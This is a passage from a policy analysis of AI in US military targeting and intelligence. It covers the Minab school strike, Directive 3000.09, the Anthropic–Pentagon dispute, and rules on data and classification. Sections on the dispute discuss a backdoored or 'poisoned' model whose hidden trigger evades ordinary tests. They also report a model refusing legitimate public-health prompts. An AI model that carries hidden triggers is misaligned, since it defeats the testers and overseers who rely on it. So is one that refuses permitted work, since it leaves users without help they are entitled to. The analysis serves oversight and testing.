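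Officials have said little about AI's role. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on March 11 that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to *Pentagon's AI hit 1,000 targets*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

### The strike on the Minab school

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds on February 28. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Al-Monitor cites media reports that the building had once been part of a military complex.

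Out-of-date information is the best-supported cause. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Months earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that an analyst warned before the strike that the target data was inaccurate. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of that report, adds that the warning went unheeded.

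AI's role is less certain. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg investigation, names Maven as the AI system the Pentagon used. But people can rely too heavily on software even when it works correctly. If the records still listed the school as a military building, Maven could have proposed it as a target while working as intended. Without the review, the public has no official finding on whether Maven proposed the school or a person took it from an older list.

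Some accounts go further than this evidence supports. Erfan's headline gives AI as the only cause, although his article lists several. In March, before any findings were public, a Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). This was an outsider's opinion about a type of weapon, not evidence about Maven.

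Former officials say that AI systems in the war largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). This is compatible with the reported findings, since software that works as programmed can still pass an old record to a hurried reviewer.

For assurance purposes, a served system includes its connected data, so a platform that presents an outdated record as a current target has failed, even if every model in it passed its tests. Each proposed target should carry the date of its newest image and the date someone last checked who uses the building. If either date is too old, the platform should hold the target back until an analyst checks it again. An analyst's warning should also stay attached to the target's record, where every tenant that uses the record will see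 it.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports that the military delayed a related intelligence review (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Stewart and Ali (2026) report that members of Congress demanded the findings on July 13 (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

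### How much time review would take

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each check can take longer than that because several people can work at once. If each target takes one person ten minutes, a thousand take 10,000 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so about seven people would need to be working at all times. That would require 21 people in eight-hour shifts, or 42 if a second person checked every target independently.

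| Pace | One target every | People reviewing at any moment, at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 340 a day, the average over the first 38 days | 4 minutes | 2 to 3 |
| 1,000 a day, as on the first day | 86 seconds | 7 |
| 5,000 a day, a rate Kane and Chaudhry cite from Manson's book | 17 seconds | 35 |
| 1,000 an hour, an Army goal | 3.6 seconds | 167 |

This illustration cannot show how the United States reviewed its targets, because the number of reviewers and the time they spent are not public. Armed forces often prepare target lists long before a war, so some targets may have had months of study but no new check on the day of the strike. The review time needed also varies widely around the average, since a radar station in the desert needs much less thought than a building on a city street.

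A reviewer who had only the old satellite image would need new images or a call to someone who knows the area to catch more of the bad targets. More time would not help. Suppose 1% of targets depend on outdated records and reviewers catch four out of five of these. Two bad targets would get through on a day with 1,000 strikes, and 26 in a campaign of 13,000.

The Army's goal would leave far less time for this. NGA's director said in May 2025 that Army leaders wanted units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If a cell of 20 people divided the targets evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

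The Pentagon seems likely to rely more on AI. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian summary of another Bloomberg report, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that includes a larger future role for AI. Speed is a poor measure of success. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

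### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's best-known rule on machines and the use of force is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that a person has selected. In the directive, an "operator" is the person using the weapon, not the organization that runs the computers. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

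Designers of both kinds of weapon must make sure the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire, so people exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide where and when to switch it on. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

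The directive requires realistic trials of a weapon before use, against an adversary who adapts to it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Any change made after initial operational testing needs appropriate new tests to confirm that safety features still work. The directive counts human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, so a proper test would have to include the people who use the weapon.

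Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The undersecretary for research joins them for the first, and the undersecretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The officials check the test plans or results, the legal review, the controls and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. All purely semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive and non-lethal systems are exempt.

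| System | Likely category | Testing under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that picks its own targets after launch | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision | Autonomous, defensive | Yes | No |
| Missile that homes in on a tank its crew has chosen | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| Software that only proposes targets | Unclear | Only if it counts as part of a weapon system | No |

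The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and Congress must be notified of such waivers. The waiver power does not cover the directive's separate testing rules. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive those, since they are not in a statute.

Maven is hard to place in these categories. It carries no explosives, and a person selects the target, so the Pentagon could treat it as an information system outside the directive. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and prioritizing them. If Maven and the missiles it helps direct counted as one weapon system, the testing rules would apply, but the senior review still would not. The Pentagon has not made public which reading it has adopted.

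CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, although a loose definition could also cover ordinary maps and databases. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions. A modest update could address the problem by applying the testing rules to any software that proposes targets for lethal force, whether or not it counts as a weapon.

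President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version had publicly appeared by December, so any changes are unknown. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, though it published the 2023 version.

### Who answers for a strike

Suppose an old database entry lists a clinic as a barracks. An image model correctly detects the building, and a language model summarizes the site as "active". An analyst accepts the summary, a legal adviser sees no objection, and a commander approves the strike.

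The commander answers for the decision to attack. The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify a target, and they are judged by the information reasonably available at the time. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An honest mistake about the clinic might not be a crime, but it becomes much harder to excuse if the screen showed that the database entry was eight years old, or if an analyst had already reported it as wrong.

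The analyst is responsible for the checks the job requires, such as comparing the summary with its sources. The legal adviser is responsible for the quality of the advice, but the commander makes the decision. Advice on a particular strike is separate from the legal review that the directive requires when the Pentagon buys or modifies a weapon, because a lawyer's approval of a weapon in peacetime does not cover every use of it.

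The developers are accountable for defects and for what they told the Pentagon about the system. For a company, this accountability comes mainly through its contract. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, keep the department's own personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, and do not make a supplier responsible for a commander's decision.

That leaves the database entry, which may be the main cause of the error. If dozens of tenants use the same database, each may assume that somebody else keeps it current. Every entry that could support a strike should have a named owner who must check it by a set date.

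### Records that would let an investigator reconstruct an output

To find out who made which mistake, an investigator has to see what each person saw. Rerunning the software may not reproduce this, so the platform has to save a record of what each person sees at the time.

| Record | What it would show in the clinic case | Closest known public requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the models and the platform | Whether anyone had tested this combination | New tests after changes to a weapon system, but no record for each output |
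| Inputs, with dates | How old the images were | Auditable data sources for weapon systems, but no duty to save each input |
| Retrieved data, as it stood then | That the entry still listed a barracks | The same |
| Settings and instructions | Whether a filter hid older warnings | None known |
| Displayed confidence and warnings | What the analyst and the commander could see | Clear feedback on a weapon's status, but no duty to save it |
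| Human edits | Whether someone changed "possibly active" to "active" | None known |
| Approval, with name and time | Who accepted the target, and how long they took | None known |

The requirements in the table come from Directive 3000.09, so they apply to Maven only if it counts as part of a weapon system. The directive also calls for data collection after a weapon enters service, as the Pentagon's chief tester directs, but it does not specify these items. The September 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software requires teams to record models and versions, but only for AI that helps write or test software. Classified rules or Central Command's own procedures may require much more, and Maven Smart System may already save some of these records.

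Storage would not be a serious obstacle. If the images and text for each target took up 50 megabytes, the records for all 13,000 would total about 650 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

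## The Anthropic dispute: can a supplier switch off or change a deployed model?

Anthropic supplied Claude, the first language model in Maven. On February 27, 2026, the day before the war against Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the lawsuits that followed, Anthropic officials swore that they could not switch off or alter a copy of Claude running on the Pentagon's national security systems, and the government offered no evidence that they could. But a supplier can still influence how such a copy behaves through the way it trains the model, and it can refuse to provide the next model.

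### How the dispute began

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed public account. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

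Anthropic's terms for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always banned the two disputed uses. The ban existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to stop a banned use. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block an answer.

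In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

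On February 24, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats conflict, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

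### What each side argued

The Pentagon is concerned that it could need Anthropic's permission in an emergency. Suppose an enemy jams the link between an armed drone and its pilot, and the drone can continue only if Claude helps it choose targets. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. A commander who respected the contract would then have to seek that exception in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

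Anthropic presented its limits partly as information about the product. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not questioning the Pentagon's military expertise. Lin's order includes no test results to support this. But the Pentagon needs suppliers to be candid about what their models can't do, and suppliers have a reason to say less if candor can get them banned. A group of 38 people working in AI told the court that the government's actions were already chilling professional debate.

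In his commentary with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen says the dispute did not settle whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. He thinks Congress should set the limits. That would be better than leaving them to contract negotiations, because the same limits would then apply to every supplier.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth announced on February 27 that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed so broad an order. On March 3 he made a formal designation under two narrower laws, and Anthropic challenged each law in a different court. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) compares the two laws. Parloff calls the designation unprecedented in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

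| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, or actions that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | March 26: designation blocked | April 8: designation left in force |
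| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: exclusion of Claude lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin found that Congress wrote section 3252 to stop covert sabotage, not to punish a company that openly insists on its contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the four-page assessment himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

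The Washington judges gave more weight to the war when they refused in April to suspend the designation. They balanced the financial risk to one company against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the model's unpredictability could itself justify the Pentagon's concern. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

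Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The judges held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive, because to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skillfully. They therefore considered Anthropic's conduct rather than its motives.

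Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, shares her concern. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

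The majority has a point that troops who lose a model during an operation are no better off because the supplier acted on principle. But if ordinary license terms can get a company labeled a supply chain risk, the label is poor evidence that its product is unsafe. A tenant cannot tell from the label whether the Pentagon found a flaw in the software or objected to the contract.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Unless the full court decides otherwise, the exclusion under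 the 2018 act stands despite the California ruling.

### Remote shutdown and silent updates

A supplier's power over a model depends on where the model runs. In an isolated, government-controlled deployment, the weights are on machines with no connection to the supplier, and the government or its contractor decides which version to run. In an ordinary online service, however, the supplier can close a customer's account or replace a model overnight.

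A supplier cannot remotely shut down a model on an isolated system unless the serving software needs a license key that the supplier must renew. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's government business, swore that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" its models once they are on the Pentagon's systems. The company that runs the cloud can still turn off the machines.

The government's position changed during the California case. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His second declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Ramasamy has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the Pentagon had the systems in its possession and did not contradict him. It had also audited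 Anthropic's technology for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any.

Isolation also prevents the supplier from silently updating the weights. Michael warned in the original assessment that Claude could "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Ramasamy answered that a deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The operator could still alter the answers by changing the serving software.

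By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" replacement model, which the Pentagon would choose to install without realizing that it contained something harmful. Isolation does not remove that danger because it comes from training.

### Refusals trained into the model

A model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them on any machine. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A military user could have similar trouble if a model trained not to help make poisons refused to summarize a report on an enemy's chemical weapons.

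Testers can find refusals like these by trying the prompts that users will send. According to Ramasamy, the Pentagon and the cloud companies already test each new Claude model before approving it. They send the model prompts that resemble real uses, then compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. The government's lawyers relied on Ramasamy's account, which is one of the few public descriptions of how the Pentagon tests a language model for national security systems, but the test results are not public.

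The government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to reflect its moral and policy views. Lin observed that the government offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss such a change. Still, ordinary tests are likely to miss behavior that depends on a rare trigger. If a hidden instruction takes effect in one request out of a million, a test with 3,000 typical prompts has about a 0.3% chance of triggering it. Testers would need to try likely triggers, such as the names of particular weapons or operations.

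The government's argument applies to every supplier, which weakens it. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models and relied instead on its loss of trust in Anthropic. The Pentagon could reasonably prefer a supplier it trusts more, but trusting a supplier does not establish how its model behaves. Any model that replaces Claude needs the same search for hidden behavior.

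### Future versions and support staff

Isolation doesn't help if the supplier refuses to provide new versions. The old model keeps working, but its weaknesses remain while rival models improve. Hegseth threatened to prevent such a refusal by using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to keep supplying its product. The government's later filings focused more on the risk of receiving a corrupted new version than on the risk of receiving none.

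A supplier can also withdraw its support staff. An isolated model would keep running without them, but the agency might take longer to diagnose faults or adapt the model to a new task. Ramasamy said Anthropic had a small role after delivery, responding to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. Trump and Hegseth evidently still valued the company's help. Hegseth said Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful during the transition.

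Some of the Pentagon's other suppliers may have more power over a deployed system than Anthropic had. OpenAI, for example, runs its own safety filters under its agreement for classified work. A company that controls the filters can alter which answers users see without changing the model's weights. Whether OpenAI can do this without the Pentagon's approval depends on contract terms and technical controls that are not public. The no-disable clause in Trump's June memorandum calls for such approval, so the Pentagon should check that OpenAI cannot change the filters without it.

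### The move to other suppliers

After Lin's March ruling, the administration withdrew the labels at issue in California and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). But the ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the designation under the 2018 act remained in force.

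In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks. The list is wider than it was before the dispute, but not all eight companies could replace Claude. Oracle, for instance, is mainly useful here as a cloud operator.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. He said Maven had moved months earlier. He did not say whether he was counting programs, users or requests, so the remaining 10% could include some of the hardest systems to change.

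It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon finished removing Anthropic's products. It had already missed its own deadline. In early March, its chief information officer ordered the products removed within 180 days, a period that ended at the start of September. News reports cited by Lin also said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April, after the removal order.

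### What has to be tested again

Replacing a model changes the served system even if the application looks the same. An agency should check the standing instructions first, because its engineers probably adjusted the wording until the old model gave good results. If they asked for "any important disagreement" between reports, one model might list every conflict over a ship's position, while another might mention only those that change the conclusion. The agency has to test the old wording with the new model and rewrite it if necessary.

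Connected tools need separate tests. A model that can search a map has to send coordinates in the format the map software requires. If the new model swaps latitude and longitude when looking for a point near the Strait of Hormuz, at 26.5° north and 56.3° east, the software would search eastern Latvia instead. An analyst would notice that mistake on a map, but might not if the software only reported that it had found no ships.

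The new model will also make different mistakes. The old one may have tended to leave out minor reports, while the new one may treat two ships with similar names as one. Filters and checklists designed to catch omissions will not catch that error, even if both models have the same average accuracy.

Users' habits are harder to test. Analysts who have used one model for a year know when to doubt it. They may have learned that "possibly" in its summaries signals weak evidence, when in the new model's summaries the word is only a stylistic variation. The agency could give experienced users answers from the new model that contain known errors, and compare how many they catch with how many they caught in the old model's answers.

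The safest way to change models is to run both for a while. Staff keep using the old model, and the new one receives copies of the same requests. If the models differ on 50 of 1,000 questions with short answers, experts can concentrate on those 50. They should also check a sample of the matching answers, because both models may be wrong in the same way.

The Pentagon had months to compare Claude with its replacements, but it has not published any comparison. Michael, the official who wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic, said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. These secondhand impressions concern preference and speed, and don't show whether the new models make fewer mistakes in the intelligence summaries that people use to choose targets.

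### One supplier or several

Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. Nguyen sees the rapid addition of rival suppliers as a hedge against any one supplier becoming a choke point. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing access to one of the world's leading AI companies. A policy of using several suppliers is weaker if the Pentagon excludes one of the strongest.

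Several models can also catch each other's mistakes, but they catch fewer when their errors overlap more. Suppose two models each miss 2% of the warnings in a set of reports. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.04% of the warnings. If the models share half their misses, both miss 1%, or 25 times as many. An agency therefore needs to measure the overlap on its own material before it counts one model as a check on another.

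Each supplier adds to the testing work. If experts need 1,000 hours to test one new version on 20 common tasks, as in the GenAI.mil example, and each supplier releases a version every two months, testing takes 6,000 hours a year for one supplier and 18,000 for three. That is three or four full-time testers for one supplier and about ten for three. The extra work is small for the whole department but considerable for the testing offices that have lost staff.

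An outage at one cloud can cut a tenant off from every model it runs there, however many it has. A Pentagon contract for a second supplier's model does not make that model a ready substitute. Moving about 90% of the classified work away from Anthropic took roughly six months, even with orders from the president and the defence secretary. For tasks that cannot stop, a tenant should keep a second model installed on a separate platform and tested with the tenant's own prompts and tools. One model is probably enough for routine drafting, since staff can do without it for a few days.

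## Intelligence agencies: whose data a model may use and how its analysis is checked

When an agency replaces a model, the same law governs what the new one may read. Intelligence agencies hold intercepted messages, reports from secret informants and records from commercial data brokers. Each kind has limits on who may search it or how long an agency may keep it, and these still apply after the agency copies the records onto shared government compute. Agencies want AI to read far more than people can. David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, said in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could "triage so much more" of what the agency collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

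### Limits that follow the data

Most of the privacy limits protect "US persons", mainly American citizens and permanent residents. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the spying that falls outside the surveillance statutes, such as intercepting foreign signals abroad. Each agency must follow procedures, approved by the attorney general, for collecting, keeping and sharing information about US persons. When this kind of spying is likely to pick up Americans' private communications, a 2014 law generally requires agencies to delete them after five years, with exceptions for messages that contain foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, among others.

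Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners end up in the same database. A special court approves the procedures for searching and deleting the messages. Someone who searches them for an American's name generally needs grounds to expect that the search will find foreign intelligence, and the agency must keep a record of the search term. In April 2024, Congress renewed the section for only two years, so engineers should make the settings that enforce these rules easy to change.

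AI makes it harder to tell who is searching for whom. Suppose an analyst asks who helped a foreign company obtain radar parts. An AI agent searches for the company, finds an American engineer in the results and then searches for her by name. The analyst never typed her name, but the second search seems to be the kind that needs a reason and a record. The software should pause when a search term identifies a US person and ask the analyst to justify the search.

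The main AI rule for the intelligence agencies is *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It leaves the details of using AI to analyze US persons' information to further guidance, and the attorney general's guidelines prevail in any conflict. Agencies may train models only on synthetic data or on data they have obtained and used lawfully.

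Agencies can also buy information that they might otherwise need a court order to obtain. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, says in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that the government may lawfully buy huge amounts of data and have AI analyze it. He warns that this could be "in effect" mass surveillance of Americans. For example, a model could list the people who attended a protest by combining data on which phones were near it, where those phones spend the night, and who owns each house, even though no single dataset identifies them as attendees.

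The intelligence agencies adopted a framework for commercial data in 2024 that calls for extra safeguards on sensitive records. Because the framework is a policy, a later director could change it without Congress. Contracts can be stricter. In March 2026, OpenAI added a term to its Pentagon agreement that bans the use of its tools for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. These terms do not restrict other suppliers' models.

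Compartments protect secrets rather than privacy, but their lists of permitted readers also apply on a shared platform.

| Data | Main rule | What the platform has to enforce | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign signals intercepted abroad | Executive Order 12333 procedures | Deletion dates and limits on sharing Americans' information | Congressional intelligence committees |
| Messages from US companies under section 702 | Statute and court-approved procedures | A reason and a record for each search about an American | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court |
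| Records from data brokers | The agencies' own framework | Extra limits on sensitive personal data | Congressional intelligence committees |
| Compartmented reports | Each compartment's access list | No access for anyone not on the list | Congressional committees |

### One question, three sets of documents

Suppose a Navy planner asks an AI assistant how many of the six destroyers assigned to the Persian Gulf will be available on the 15th. Maintenance records show two ships in dock until the 20th, and deployment schedules show a third leaving the region on the 10th. Plans in a closed compartment reserve two of the remaining three ships for a secret operation starting on the 12th. The planner is allowed to read the maintenance records and the schedules, but not the plans.

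The answer from the two permitted sets is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. If the model reads all three sets, the answer is 1. Even if the application hides every link to the secret plans, the planner can compare this answer with the permitted documents and see that two destroyers are missing. The summary therefore reveals that those ships have a secret task that week, even though it doesn't mention the plans.

Telling the model to keep the plans secret is a weak defence. It may disclose them anyway, or it may withhold them but still give a number that they influenced. Refusing to answer a question about one week is also a clue if the model answers the same question about all the other weeks.

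The application should therefore look up what the planner may read before it searches, and then search only those two libraries. Filtering the results after the search, before the model reads them, is safer than hiding links but can still make the answer worse. If the search picks the ten best passages overall and seven come from the secret plans, removing them leaves three. Useful passages from the permitted libraries may have ranked eleventh or twelfth, and the planner never gets them.

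Checking first can also leave the planner with a wrong answer. The planner's documents support the answer "three", but only one ship will actually be free. Someone who can read the plans has to catch the conflict before the planner commits the ships, as they would without AI. Too much secrecy is also a failure under the agencies' rules. ODNI requires AI's data access to follow an older principle, the "responsibility to provide" intelligence to colleagues who need it.

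The permitted answer may be too secret for the planner's network. Neither permitted set contains the number three, and an enemy who learned it would know when the fleet was weakest. American classification rules allow officials to classify a compilation if the items together reveal something they do not reveal separately. The Navy could therefore classify the number as Top Secret even though both sets are only Secret. An assistant on a Secret network should then withhold it, although the planner may read every document used to produce it.

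Document permissions cannot catch sensitive combinations of facts, because each permission covers a single document. Officials would have to identify risky combinations in advance, such as dock dates with deployment dates, and they will miss some. The software would then send any answer that uses a listed combination to a classification officer. A planner could always have combined these dates with a calculator, but an assistant can do it for every ship and every week in seconds.

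### Why training is harder to control than retrieval

Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described the agencies' dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." But a model given too little information can't do its job.

Retrieval eases the dilemma because the documents stay separate from the model. If an agency must delete an intercepted message after five years, an engineer removes it from the index, along with any stored copies, so the model can no longer look it up. The engineer can also restrict a document to certain readers, because each passage keeps its own label.

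Training spreads a document's influence across billions of weights, which other documents also shape. "Unlearning" methods make a model less likely to repeat particular material, but the material can sometimes resurface. The dependable remedy is to retrain without the document, starting from a version of the model that had not seen it. If some of the training data expired every month, the agency would have to retrain the model monthly.

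The weights also carry no labels that would let a model use a fact for one reader and withhold it from another. An agency could train a separate model for each combination of compartments, but ten compartments allow 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, combinations. Few of these would have any readers, but even a few dozen models would be expensive to train and test.

ODNI requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether a model could reasonably reveal or recreate the classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its output must carry the highest classification and most restrictive markings found in that data, unless established classification guidance supports something else. If a model trained on the destroyers' secret plans translated a weather report, the translation would by default carry the compartment's markings. The rule is safe, but it would make a model trained on a wide range of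 classified data nearly useless to most of the agency.

The Pentagon is nevertheless considering letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure environments, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. Until now, models could read such data but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. The department would first measure how well models perform after training on unclassified data.

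These safeguards address the risk that a company might take or leak the data. They do less to keep one government user from learning another's secrets, which is the purpose of compartments. A narrow model would avoid most of this problem. For example, the Pentagon could train a model only on radar recordings and give it only to people already allowed to see all of them. Whether any company has begun training models on classified data is not public.

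### The classification pilot

Access checks work only if documents have the right labels, and the Pentagon wants AI to help with labeling too. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system, the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to start within six months. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

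That phrase could describe either a searchable record of officials' decisions or a system that makes the decisions itself. The difference matters because an official who signs a decision can be asked to explain it. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use.

An Air Force notice from August says the existing process suffers from outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Feinberg's memo says the old procedures keep data from other units that need it. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such mistakes but warned that it could also make new ones faster. If software mislabeled 0.1% of the backlog, about 140,000 pages would be wrong.

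The overall error rate would be a poor measure of the pilot, because marking a lunch menu Secret wastes time while marking an informant's address unclassified could get someone killed. Experts should label a sample of documents without seeing the software's answers, then count overclassification and underclassification separately. Wallin also warns that an adversary can piece together secrets from separately declassified items, a danger that software would miss if it judged the destroyers' records one page at a time. The sample should therefore include groups of documents as well as single pages.

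On a shared platform, one wrong label from ACME would mislead every assistant that relied on it, even if their access checks worked perfectly.

### How analysts must support their judgments

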